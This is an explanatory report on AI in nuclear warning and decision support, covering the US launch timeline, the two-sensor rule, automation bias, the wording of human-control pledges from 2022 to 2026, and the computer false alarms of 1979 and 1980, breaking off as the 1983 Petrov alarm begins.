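# AI in nuclear warning and decision support: what pledges of human control over launch leave out

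## How a nuclear attack warning becomes a launch decision

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the mix of sensors, networks, command posts, people and procedures through which a government learns of a nuclear attack, chooses a response and sends orders to its nuclear forces. Every nuclear-armed state has some form of NC3. The American version began in the 1950s with a line of radar stations across the Arctic to spot Soviet bombers, and has grown piecemeal into about 250 separate systems, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). A presidential launch order must always get through, and no weapon may ever go off without one. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) calls these two demands "always" and "never". They conflict because a faster launch leaves less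 time to discover a false alarm.

Several governments have pledged that a human will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Critics reply that a leader bases that decision on a warning and a list of options that other people have prepared, increasingly with software and perhaps soon with AI. Judging that criticism requires knowing what happens in the minutes before the decision. The process is easiest to follow in the United States, where the president alone can order a launch and officials publish more about it than their counterparts elsewhere.

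### From the satellite to the order

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives the minute-by-minute timeline below for a Russian attack. Bruce Blair was a missile launch officer who became a critic of rapid-launch policy, and the timeline is his informed estimate, not an official schedule.

When a Russian intercontinental missile leaves its silo, its engines burn for the first four to seven minutes. About one minute after launch, an American infrared satellite detects the hot plume. The data go at once to warning teams at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, at US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, and at the Pentagon's command centre. By minute four, the teams must report how confident they are that nuclear missiles threaten North America. Blair lists the possible answers as no, medium or high confidence.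 Medium or high confidence leads to a call to the president.

Between minutes four and nine, officers notify the president and connect whichever advisers they can reach to a telephone or video conference. Around minute nine, the STRATCOM commander describes the threat, explains the response options and their consequences (mainly the number of Russian civilians each would kill), and recommends an option. Blair allots about a minute to this briefing.

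In Blair's timeline, ground radars first pick up the missiles in mid-flight, between minutes ten and fifteen. Cortino and Murphy place these radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain. The warning teams confirm the attack, and computers refine the predicted points of impact. The president hears the update, consults anyone still on the line and has until about minute seventeen to decide. The president then tells the Pentagon war room which option to carry out and reads out a code as proof of identity. The war room sends the order by minute twenty, in a message half the length of a tweet. Missile crews check it against their own codes, and the first American missiles leave at about minute twenty-two. Russian warheads start landing between minutes twenty-seven and thirty.

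That leaves the president about seven minutes to think. Other estimates are close. The Congressional Research Service, in a separate brief on launch authority, says some analysts put the figure at under ten minutes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, works backwards from the launch procedures, which take two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarines, and arrives at 18 to 28 minutes for warning and decision together. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, since most of the numbers come from a small circle of specialists who read each other's work.

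The Congressional Research Service notes that a missile fired from a submarine closer to American shores might arrive in half the time, which would be roughly fifteen minutes. Blair's timeline does not cover that case, but its intervals allow a rough estimate. In his account, five minutes pass between the president's decision and the first American launch, and another five before the last missile of the salvo is launched. To launch the whole salvo within fifteen minutes, the president would have to decide at minute five, before the STRATCOM commander has started the briefing. To launch only the first missiles, the president would have until minute ten, when the briefing ends. Neither case leaves any time to deliberate after the briefing. These are not real timings, since crews would compress the earlier stages and radars might well detect a nearby launch sooner, but they suggest that the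 president's deliberation and the briefing would shrink first.

Analysts disagree about how much time pressure a president would face. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) dispute the common view that an alarm leads inexorably to launch in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that the Institute for Defense Analyses carried out at Congress's request. They argue that a president can take as long as he or she likes, because American submarines at sea would survive a first strike and could retaliate hours later. The pressure to fire land-based missiles before they are destroyed would therefore become serious only if a massive strike looked likely to succeed, which they consider extremely unlikely. By contrast, Blair (2014) quotes General Lee Butler, who commanded the strategic forces as the Cold War ended, complaining that military planners had built a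 process that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch" before the first warhead arrived.

Butler described habits inside the command during his career, and Chambers and colleagues described policy and capability a generation later, so both may be right. But whether a president decides to wait or to launch, the decision still depends on a confidence rating from minute four and a recommendation from minute nine.

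### Why two kinds of sensor

The main technical safeguard against a false alarm is dual phenomenology, the rule that an attack warning should rest on two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. In the American system these are normally infrared satellites, which detect heat, and ground radars, which detect radio echoes.

Warning systems combine infrared satellites and radar because each fails in different ways. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly censored STRATCOM manual from 2011, which lists the aurora, solar glare and interference among the background noise that operators must distinguish from a real launch. Glare may look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but a radar pointed at the same stretch of sky gets no echo from it. A second infrared satellite of the same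 design would help much less, because the same glare might cause a false detection on both.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the sensors' false alarms being independent. Suppose each sensor produces a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If the causes are unrelated, both will be wrong on the same day once in a million days, or about once in 2,700 years. But if a tenth of those false alarms come from something the two sensors share, such as a computer that handles both data streams, both will be wrong together on about one day in ten thousand, or once in 27 years. In general, if *p* is each sensor's false-alarm rate and *c* is the rate of faults that hit both at once, the joint rate is roughly *c* + (*p* − *c*)². The second term is tiny, so shared faults account for nearly all the risk, and improving either sensor on its own barely helps.

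The two sensors share a communications processor, described in the 2011 manual, which combines their reports into a single picture. Each report travels over a fast link and a slower backup link, and the processor deletes the second copy so that nobody mistakes one event for two. The software is old and simple, and the Pentagon may have replaced it since, but in the manual's description it handles the reports from both sensors before they reach the people who are supposed to compare them.

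The same worry applies more strongly to sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one picture or alert. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, expect warning systems to use AI for fusion, to cut false positives and confirm threats faster. That could well work, but it could also turn two separate readings into one number. The crew would then be unable to tell an error in the fusion software from agreement between satellite and radar.

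Chambers and colleagues describe two further checks. Human analysts interpret the data and ask whether an attack makes sense given the international situation, and a conference then brings together several independent sources. Chambers and colleagues also write that signals must meet the two-sensor rule before anyone assesses them as a viable threat. This is hard to reconcile with Blair's timeline, in which the president hears a recommendation before the radars have detected anything. Perhaps the early rating is provisional and the radar data turn it into a formal assessment. If so, the two-sensor check comes after the most senior people involved have begun to consider retaliation.

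According to the manual, the balance between catching every launch and avoiding false reports can be adjusted, but the potential for false reports "can never be eliminated". Commanders deliberately accept more false alarms about short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad to get warnings faster. For an attack on North America, the manual requires warning that is both timely and unambiguous.

### Warning before anything has been launched

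All of this concerns early warning, which means detecting and assessing missiles already in flight. Strategic warning is a judgment, before any launch, that an adversary is preparing to attack. Sources use these terms inconsistently. Saltini and colleagues put satellites and radars under "strategic warning", and Hayes criticizes STRATCOM's manual for conflating a warning measured in minutes with one measured in days. The distinction matters because the two activities fail in different ways.

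Early warning concerns whether missiles are in the air and where they will land, which will be clear to everyone within half an hour. Strategic warning concerns what another government intends. The evidence is troop movements, intercepted messages, satellite photographs of bomber bases and spies' reports, and much of it fits an exercise, a bluff or fear as well as it fits an attack. Analysts can't confirm an intention with a second sensor. If the other side never attacks, they may not learn whether the warning was false or the enemy changed its mind.

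There is still a good case for more warning of this sort, which Chambers and colleagues call "pre-tactical". They recommend improving it because it would let officials start working on options hours or days sooner, and they say the habit of watching for such signs has declined since the Cold War. They also think a president is less likely to launch in response to an attack that isn't happening than to misread a real conflict in progress. But if analysts weigh a radar or satellite alert against the international situation, an earlier, mistaken judgment that war is coming makes a false alert more believable.

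### Other countries, and what nobody outside can know

Much less is public about Russia and China. Saltini and colleagues describe the Russian system as vast and decades old, like the American one, with hundreds of nodes on the ground, in the air and in space under a single decision-maker. They say China has a far simpler system with no Cold War equipment to work around, so it can adopt new technology quickly. By Blair's figures, American land-based missiles take roughly half an hour to reach Russia, so the Kremlin can hardly have more time to decide than Washington. Any more exact account of the stages, confidence ratings or confirmation rules in Moscow or Beijing would be a guess.

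Public information about even the American system has large gaps. Governments classify most information about NC3, and Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, concludes that outsiders can reach only an "approximate understanding" of it. The STRATCOM manual that Hayes analysed was released through a freedom-of-information request seven years after its date, with passages blacked out, and he warns that newer instructions may have replaced it. Claims that AI already does a particular job in nuclear warning are therefore usually inferred from budget papers, testimony and contract notices. Claims that it does not are no better founded, because one would expect official silence in either case. Old false alarms and mistaken shootdowns are better documented because investigators have examined them in public, so much of the useful evidence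 about how people work with warning machines comes from systems that predate modern AI.

### Where software enters, and how people misuse it

The upstream steps are those that shape a launch order before it is given. Software can change the outcome at three of them. In detection, a program separates possible launches from noise, and no human sees what it filters out. In threat assessment, people and programs turn a set of tracks into a confidence rating, a missile count, a list of likely targets and a judgment of the enemy's intent. The third step is drafting the options. According to an article by Blair for the Arms Control Association, the satchel that follows the president everywhere holds the war plans and a one-page graphic of the major options. Chambers and colleagues note that the less time there is, the more the choice depends on plans STRATCOM wrote beforehand. A president with seven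 minutes can choose any option on the page but has very little ability to add one.

Saltini points out that simple rule-based programs have helped with early warning, targeting and launch logistics since the Cold War. In most of these roles, the software is a decision-support system, which gives a person an assessment or a recommendation but leaves the formal choice to them.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, as when someone accepts every change a spellchecker suggests without rereading the sentence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two kinds of mistake that result. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice, such as following a satnav onto a closed road. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. The paper describes the first fatal American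 crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, in which the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky and the driver, who had been watching a film, did not brake.

People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject correct advice from a machine. For example, a driver who got lost once using a satnav might ignore it the next day and get stuck in a traffic jam it had tried to avoid. A warning crew can make either mistake. Training crews to doubt the machine will stop some false alarms, but it may also lead them to dismiss a real warning. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) think that well-used automation could make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time, but they fear that operators will defer to it in a crisis instead of using their own judgment.

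A human is "in the loop" if the machine cannot act until a person approves, and "on the loop" if the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. An American president, who must choose an option and read out a code, is in the loop for the launch. At earlier steps, such as when software distinguishes a missile's plume from glare at minute one or when the warning is rated at minute four, a person may be in the loop, on the loop, or able to see only the alerts that a program has let through.

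## What the human-control pledges promise and what they leave out

A human-control pledge is a government's statement, law or joint declaration that humans will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Governments have made several since 2022. Their wording varies, though commentators tend to treat them as one promise. Some cover only the decision or the order, while others also cover the actions that "inform" the decision, which ought to include at least part of the earlier work on warnings and options.

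### The 2022 wording

The broadest American pledge is one sentence in the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), a public statement of the administration's nuclear policy. The department promised to keep people "in the loop" for actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending nuclear use. Executing a decision means carrying out the order, and informing it presumably means telling the president what is happening and what the choices are. On that reading, the pledge covers the confidence rating at minute four of Blair's timeline and the STRATCOM commander's briefing at minute nine.

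The sentence does not mention AI, warning or options, and the department did not explain which actions count as "critical". A duty officer's confidence rating surely counts. It is less clear whether a program's decision to discard a faint signal as solar glare does. Few people would call that an action that informs the president, but if the signal was a missile, the president will not hear about it.

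Two former Biden administration officials described the sentence's origin in an interview, ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. Chris McGuire, who was at the White House in 2021, traces the idea to the National Security Commission on AI, which recommended that year that the government restrict AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. He recalls Pentagon officials finding the proposal "weird", and he thinks it got into the review almost because they had bigger problems. Pranay Vaddi, who ran arms control policy at the National Security Council, says it was the first official policy of its kind among the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes as nuclear powers. McGuire's account is a reason not to read too much into the word "informing", since officials who gave the sentence so little attention may never have meant to require a human check at every step before the launch order.

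In July 2022, three of those five states, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, made a joint version in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a working paper for an NPT review conference. They promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. They did not define "control", so it is hard to tell whether the pledge requires more than a human in the loop. Separately, they promised procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". They did not connect the two promises, which belong together because a person with no time cannot check anything.

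### Seoul, and a phrase the newspapers cut

The United States then tried to bring in other countries by putting the joint sentence into a proposed political declaration on military AI in February 2023, but it removed the sentence before publishing the final version in November. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* quotes Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, as saying the government did not want it to become "a stumbling block" for states that might otherwise endorse the declaration. She did not say which states had objected.

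The Blueprint for Action from the September 2024 summit in Seoul on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM, 2024) repeats the 2022 wording almost unchanged. It says that maintaining human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use is "especially crucial".

Most people who know the Seoul text probably know a shortened version. AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) quoted it as covering "all actions... concerning nuclear weapons employment", leaving out the words "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", and GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) made the same cut. The short version sounds sweeping, but it does not show that the signatories included actions that inform a decision, an area critics say governments have neglected.

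Another paragraph in the blueprint lists AI decision-support systems for combat among the uses that deserve particular attention. A separate one recommends that personnel be able to "adequately understand, explain, trace and trust" what military AI produces. This recommendation comes closer than anything else in the pledges to a demand that the human be able to check the machine. But it applies to military AI in general, and the paragraph on nuclear weapons does not repeat it.

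GZERO Media counted 60 endorsements of the blueprint from the 100 countries present, and RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, puts the number at more than 60. AFP noted that the blueprint is not legally binding and that China attended but did not sign.

### What China accepted, and where Russia stands

Two months later, China did accept a shorter sentence, at a meeting between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in Lima (Nextgov, *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities*, 2024). Both governments recorded the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). The sentence omits the terms "informing" and "executing". Taken literally, it would let software detect an attack, rate the warning and draft the options, as long as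 a person made the final choice.

Vaddi told ChinaTalk that this was a "much simpler, less expansive statement" than the American one. He would not call it an agreement, but he considers it a win when Washington and Beijing publish the same sentence after a meeting.

In 2023, Lawfare suggested two reasons Beijing might hold back. The United States had already bound itself, so it had no concession to offer in return, and people tend to devalue a proposal because an adversary makes it. Both conditions still held in November 2024. The narrower wording may explain why Beijing agreed then, though that is a guess.

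Russia has made none of these pledges. In January 2022 it joined the other four NPT nuclear powers in declaring that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, but that statement does not address automation. Russia's position matters because of Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, a system the Soviet Union built to launch a retaliatory strike even if Soviet leaders were dead. In November 2026, Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* relayed a *South China Morning Post* report that the three countries were discussing human control of nuclear use on the sidelines of the APEC summit, a meeting of Pacific Rim leaders, in Shenzhen. This account is second-hand and gives no result. According to the same article, no nuclear-armed state backed a UN resolution on the subject in December 2025.

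### What American law adds

The U.S. Congress declared in Section 1638 of the *FY2025 National Defense Authorization Act*, an annual defence policy law enacted in December 2024, that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. A positive action is a deliberate one, such as entering a code or turning a key. This clause also omits the word "informing", so, read strictly, it covers only what happens after the president has decided.

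In Section 1638, Congress stated that AI could strengthen the security of early warning networks and make planning more efficient, but cautioned against exposing the country's most critical strategic assets to compromise. Encode, an advocacy group, helped develop the provision. Its *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* describes the intended result as allowing AI in early warning while reserving final authorization for humans. The gap that critics complain about therefore looks deliberate, at least in American law. The section is also only a statement of policy, with no penalties, reporting requirements or limits on spending.

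The act for fiscal 2026 seems to have added nothing on this point. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists a team to assess AI models and a steering committee on advanced AI, but no clause on nuclear launch. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* covers the nuclear provisions and mentions none about AI. Both are selective summaries, so they may omit a minor clause.

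In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft legislation for fiscal 2027 that would forbid the military to use AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that a bipartisan group in Congress had sought such a ban since 2023. He also notes that the committee did not take up a bill, introduced eight days earlier by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, that would ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. Targeting is part of drafting the launch options, so the committee's ban would cover the launch decision but not this earlier step.

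Even this narrower ban may not become law. According to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, the House passed its version of the defence bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version that month in protest over the war with Iran. In mid-November, with both the defence bill and the year's defence spending still unresolved, Defense Daily's *Kaine* quoted Senator Tim Kaine as expecting them to "get resolved at the same time".

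### The US–China talks of autumn 2026

Xi visited the White House in September 2026, and the US and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Lonergan says the arrangement has no enforcement or verification. In November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying he expected the two sides to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

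Presidents Donald Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes Bessent telling CNBC afterwards that the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements released after the talks mention the agreement. According to TechRadar, neither government has publicly explained how the agreement would work or how it would be monitored.

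On its face, "any military decisions" covers more than the earlier pledges, including an officer's decision to rate a missile warning as high confidence. But "involved" is weaker than "in control", and the only evidence for the agreement is one minister's account of a conversation. So the Lima sentence of 2024 still seems to be the only text on human control of nuclear weapons that both countries have published in the same words.

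The table compares the pledges by the people they bind and the steps they cover.

| Pledge | Who is bound | Step covered | Warning or options mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | The US government, as policy | Informing and executing the president's decisions | Not by name, though "informing" plausibly includes both |
| US–UK–France paper, 2022 | Three governments, as policy | Informing and executing sovereign decisions | Not by name, though "informing" plausibly includes both |
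| Seoul blueprint, 2024 | About 60 states, not legally; China did not sign | Informing and executing sovereign decisions | Not by name; combat decision support appears in a separate paragraph |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The US and China, as parallel statements | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US defence act for fiscal 2025 | The US government, as a statement of policy | Execution of the president's decisions | Yes, as areas where AI could help |
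| Senate draft for fiscal 2027 | The US military, if Congress enacts it | The decision to launch or detonate | No; the committee left out a proposed ban on AI targeting |
| Trump–Xi understanding, 2026 | The US and China, by Bessent's account | Human involvement in "any military decisions" | No |

### The criticism as an argument

Critics of the pledges make much the same case in different words. Written out with its premises, it runs like this:

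1. The launch order depends on the assessment of the attack and on the options that officers put before the leader.
2. The pledge covers only the order.
3. If the leader cannot check the assessment and the options in time, they settle the order.
4. In a real alert, the leader cannot check them in time.

If all this is true and software produces the assessment and the options, the software determines the order even though the government has kept its pledge of human control.

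Few people dispute that a launch order depends on the assessment and options that precede it. The Biden–Xi statement and American law cover only the order. The posture review, the three-power paper and the Seoul blueprint, as worded, also cover earlier steps. Critics can still point out that none of these three documents specifies what the human at an earlier step must be able to see, how long that person must have, or what happens if he or she disagrees with the software. Without such requirements, an officer who approves every alert within five seconds still counts as being in the loop.

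Unchecked inputs determine whether a leader orders a launch only if the leader feels unable to wait. Chambers and colleagues pointed out that a president who cannot verify a warning can still wait, but General Butler worried that a leader might feel unable to.

The claim about time is the most contested. Blair's timeline of about seven minutes supports it. The Department of Defense rejects it for the cases it thinks most likely. In the same paragraph of the posture review as the human-in-the-loop sentence, the department writes that in the most plausible scenarios "there would be time for full deliberation", and that the United States does not rely on launching under attack. That may well be right about a limited strike in a regional war, but it is less reassuring about a large surprise attack, which the warning system exists to detect.

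More time would not always help. Strategic warning can allow days for analysis, but it concerns an adversary's intentions, which a second sensor cannot confirm. If software has ranked the evidence, analysts may depend on that software as much after a week as the president does after seven minutes.

### A weak claim and a strong one

Critics often conflate the weak claim that AI influences the launch decision with the strong claim that the human role becomes nominal, meaning that a person approves what the software has in effect already decided. The two claims need different evidence.

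In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams makes the weaker claim that AI could affect how leaders detect threats, interpret warnings, judge an adversary's intentions and weigh their options. She also raises the stronger claim as a possibility, questioning what "meaningful human control" amounts to if AI has shortened the time available so much that humans are "compelled to rely on AI to keep up".

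Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, also worries about time pressure. He told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations in wartime. He conceded that there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or escalate a war, and said that "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price".

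The weak claim is almost certainly true wherever the military uses AI for warning or planning, but it doesn't prove much. Radars and advisers influence the decision too, and nobody concludes that the president is a figurehead. The strong claim would make the pledges close to worthless, but it depends on the premises about time and the leader's unwillingness to wait, which are the hardest to establish. Evidence that AI is in the warning system supports only the weak claim.

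### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the pledges mostly accept that they are narrow, but argue that they set a floor. McGuire told ChinaTalk that people sometimes misstate the idea as "no AI in NC3", which he calls "profoundly wrong". He thinks AI has to be throughout the system and will greatly improve detection and early warning, while "pressing the button must stay with the president". On this view, the pledges leave out the other steps deliberately, because keeping AI out of warning would give up a real gain in safety.

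Defenders can also argue that even the narrow wording was hard to get. The United States had to drop the sentence with "informing" from its 2023 declaration, and China agreed only to the shortest version. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, sets this against the wider state of arms control in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor, and that year's NPT review conference ended without an agreed document. Perry World House says cooperation prompted by concern about AI has made modest progress in the meantime, and thinks agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may have more potential than those in neighbouring areas. If so, it may be worth accepting shorter wording to get China's agreement.

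This is a fair defence of the Lima statement. It works less well for American law, because Congress needed only its own agreement and the president's signature. Calling a pledge a floor also implies that later pledges will add to it, but in Section 1638 Congress promised less than the posture review had two years earlier. The best counterargument is that the Senate draft, if it passes, would be a legal prohibition, whereas any new administration can rewrite a posture review. Vaddi says much of the debate outside government is now about how to make the commitments real. He sees secrecy as the main difficulty, because checking whether either country is keeping its word would require knowing how its military uses AI.

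Another reply is that leaders have relied on computers for decades. Rule-based programs have helped with warning and targeting since the Cold War, as Saltini points out, and no state has launched a nuclear weapon on a computer's bad advice in that time. Williams, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, answers that past safety reviews assumed that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can adequately test them. She thinks AI may break both assumptions. The historical record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it contains so few serious false alarms.

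### Putting a number on the human check

The disagreement over the strong claim is partly a disagreement about quantities, which a simple formula can separate:

rate of wrongful acceptance = rate of wrong machine outputs × acceptance rate

The acceptance rate is the share of wrong machine outputs that the human accepts. The human check catches nearly all of these errors when the rate is close to zero, but is only nominal when it is close to one.

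Suppose a warning system produces ten false attack warnings a year and the crew accepts one in fifty as real. The crew then accepts a false warning once every five years on average. If better software cuts the false warnings to two a year, but the crew comes to trust it so much that it accepts one in five, it will accept a false warning every two and a half years, twice as often as before. In general, better software reduces wrongful acceptance only if the acceptance rate rises by a smaller factor than the error rate falls. These numbers are invented, and only evidence can show whether crews really relax this much.

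A nuclear warning also passes through several people, each of whom accepts some share of the false warnings that reach them. The overall acceptance rate is the product of those shares. If the crew accepts one in ten, and the STRATCOM commander and the president each accept half of what reaches them, the overall rate is 1/10 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one in forty. If the commander and the president believe whatever the crew has confirmed, their shares rise to one and the overall rate is one in ten. The president still chooses an option and reads out a code in that case, but adds no protection against a false warning. A pledge that covers only the launch order concerns the president's share and does nothing about the crew's.

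The formula counts only commission errors, so a crew that rejected every warning would get a perfect score of zero even if it ignored a real attack. It also leaves out cases in which the machine was right and people misread it.

Nobody has launched nuclear weapons on a false warning, so the observed acceptance rate for the whole chain is zero, but a short run of rejections cannot rule out a much higher true rate. Suppose people had rejected five out of five serious false alarms. If the true acceptance rate were 45 per cent, that would still happen about one time in twenty (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). After ten rejections out of ten, a true rate of 26 per cent would be equally hard to exclude. The calculation treats alarms as alike and independent, which real ones are not. Because we cannot tell how good the human check is by counting nuclear alarms, the reasons people rejected each one matter more, along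 with evidence from air defence and experiments, where people have accepted wrong outputs.

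## The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Three times between 1979 and 1983, computers reported a nuclear attack that was not happening, and each time the people on duty did not believe it. The American cases are unusually well documented because the Pentagon, the Senate and Congress's auditors all investigated them. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, published many of the declassified papers in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). What is known about the Soviet case comes mostly from interviews that one officer gave years later.

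*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators to the Armed Services Committee, describes the American warning network of the time. NORAD analysed the data from every sensor and sent the results to three other command posts: the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles also sent data directly to all four posts, so an officer at SAC could compare NORAD's analysis with reports straight from those sensors.

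Officers who saw something suspicious could call a missile display conference among the command posts. The next step up was a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior commanders. The last was a missile attack conference with the president, which nobody had ever called.

### An exercise on the live screens, November 1979

Early on 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays showed a mass Soviet missile raid. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, wrote in a memo to President Jimmy Carter that the screens had shown more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The memo is attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a covering note by William Odom, a White House military aide. A later headline from the National Security Archive gives a total of 1,400 missiles of all kinds. The picture was convincing because it came from a test scenario. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked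 Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that operators saw the unmistakable signs of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missile silos.

About ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Sources disagree about whether the nuclear forces went on higher alert. Brown told Carter that no one had ordered them to. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the underground launch centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning, which could have happened without such an order. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, contradicts Brown, writing that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown was closer to the events, but he also had an interest in making them seem under control.

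The human check worked quickly. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. According to Brown, the final verdict came in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data was on the live system for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to declare with confidence that no attack was under way.

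According to the National Security Archive, software that simulated an attack was running as a test of NORAD's new computers when it reached the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, which the Archive calls a distortion. Investigators never found out how the simulation reached the display. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote after four months of testing that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but did not get the money.

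Brown assured Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. Four months later, test data was mistaken for real data on two consecutive days. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a radar computer treated a simulated target as real on 5 March, and someone set a switch wrongly at a satellite ground station in Australia on 6 March. No forces reacted. The staff recognised the second error at once because the testers had notified every user 72 hours in advance and kept a telephone line open throughout.

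### A faulty chip, June 1980

On 28 May 1980, SAC's screen showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds, and the backup centre's screen showed 9,000 for about as long. Nobody acted on the warnings, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

The fault recurred at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Within two minutes of the first display, the SAC duty controller still sent the alert crews to their bombers and tankers to start the engines. The screen cleared and the crews shut the engines down, but they stayed in their aircraft.

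According to Brown's next memo to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles six minutes after the first display. At twelve minutes, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles, and the duty officer there called a missile display conference. The screen then changed to 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly landed.

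According to *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper from the National Security Archive, NORAD judged the data false soon after that conference began. About ten minutes later, the Pentagon officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference anyway. Hart and Goldwater say the purpose was to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Because the conference was in session, Pacific Command launched its airborne command post after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

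NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, which reappeared on 6 June, three days after the previous false alarm. Screens showed 2,000 missiles at SAC, six at the Pentagon and 2,020 at the backup centre. SAC started its aircraft engines again and ended its alert after 17 minutes. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) confirms that the Pentagon called only a missile display conference this time.

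Investigators blamed a 46-cent computer chip. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip, in the computer that prepared these messages, randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route, so it never showed the false numbers, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending to the other posts.

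The explanation is not quite complete, because random twos cannot turn zeros into 9,000 or six. Brown also reported in July that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, treats the failures of both years as preventable and attributes them to procedural errors and faulty software design. NORAD gave the line check its own format, so that a garbled check could no longer look like an attack, and added an alarm for outgoing attack messages.

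### The Soviet satellite alarm, September 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. Relations with Washington were very poor, and Soviet leaders feared an American first strike. According to Petrov, the computer showed one missile, then four more, and rated the alert's reliability as the highest possible.

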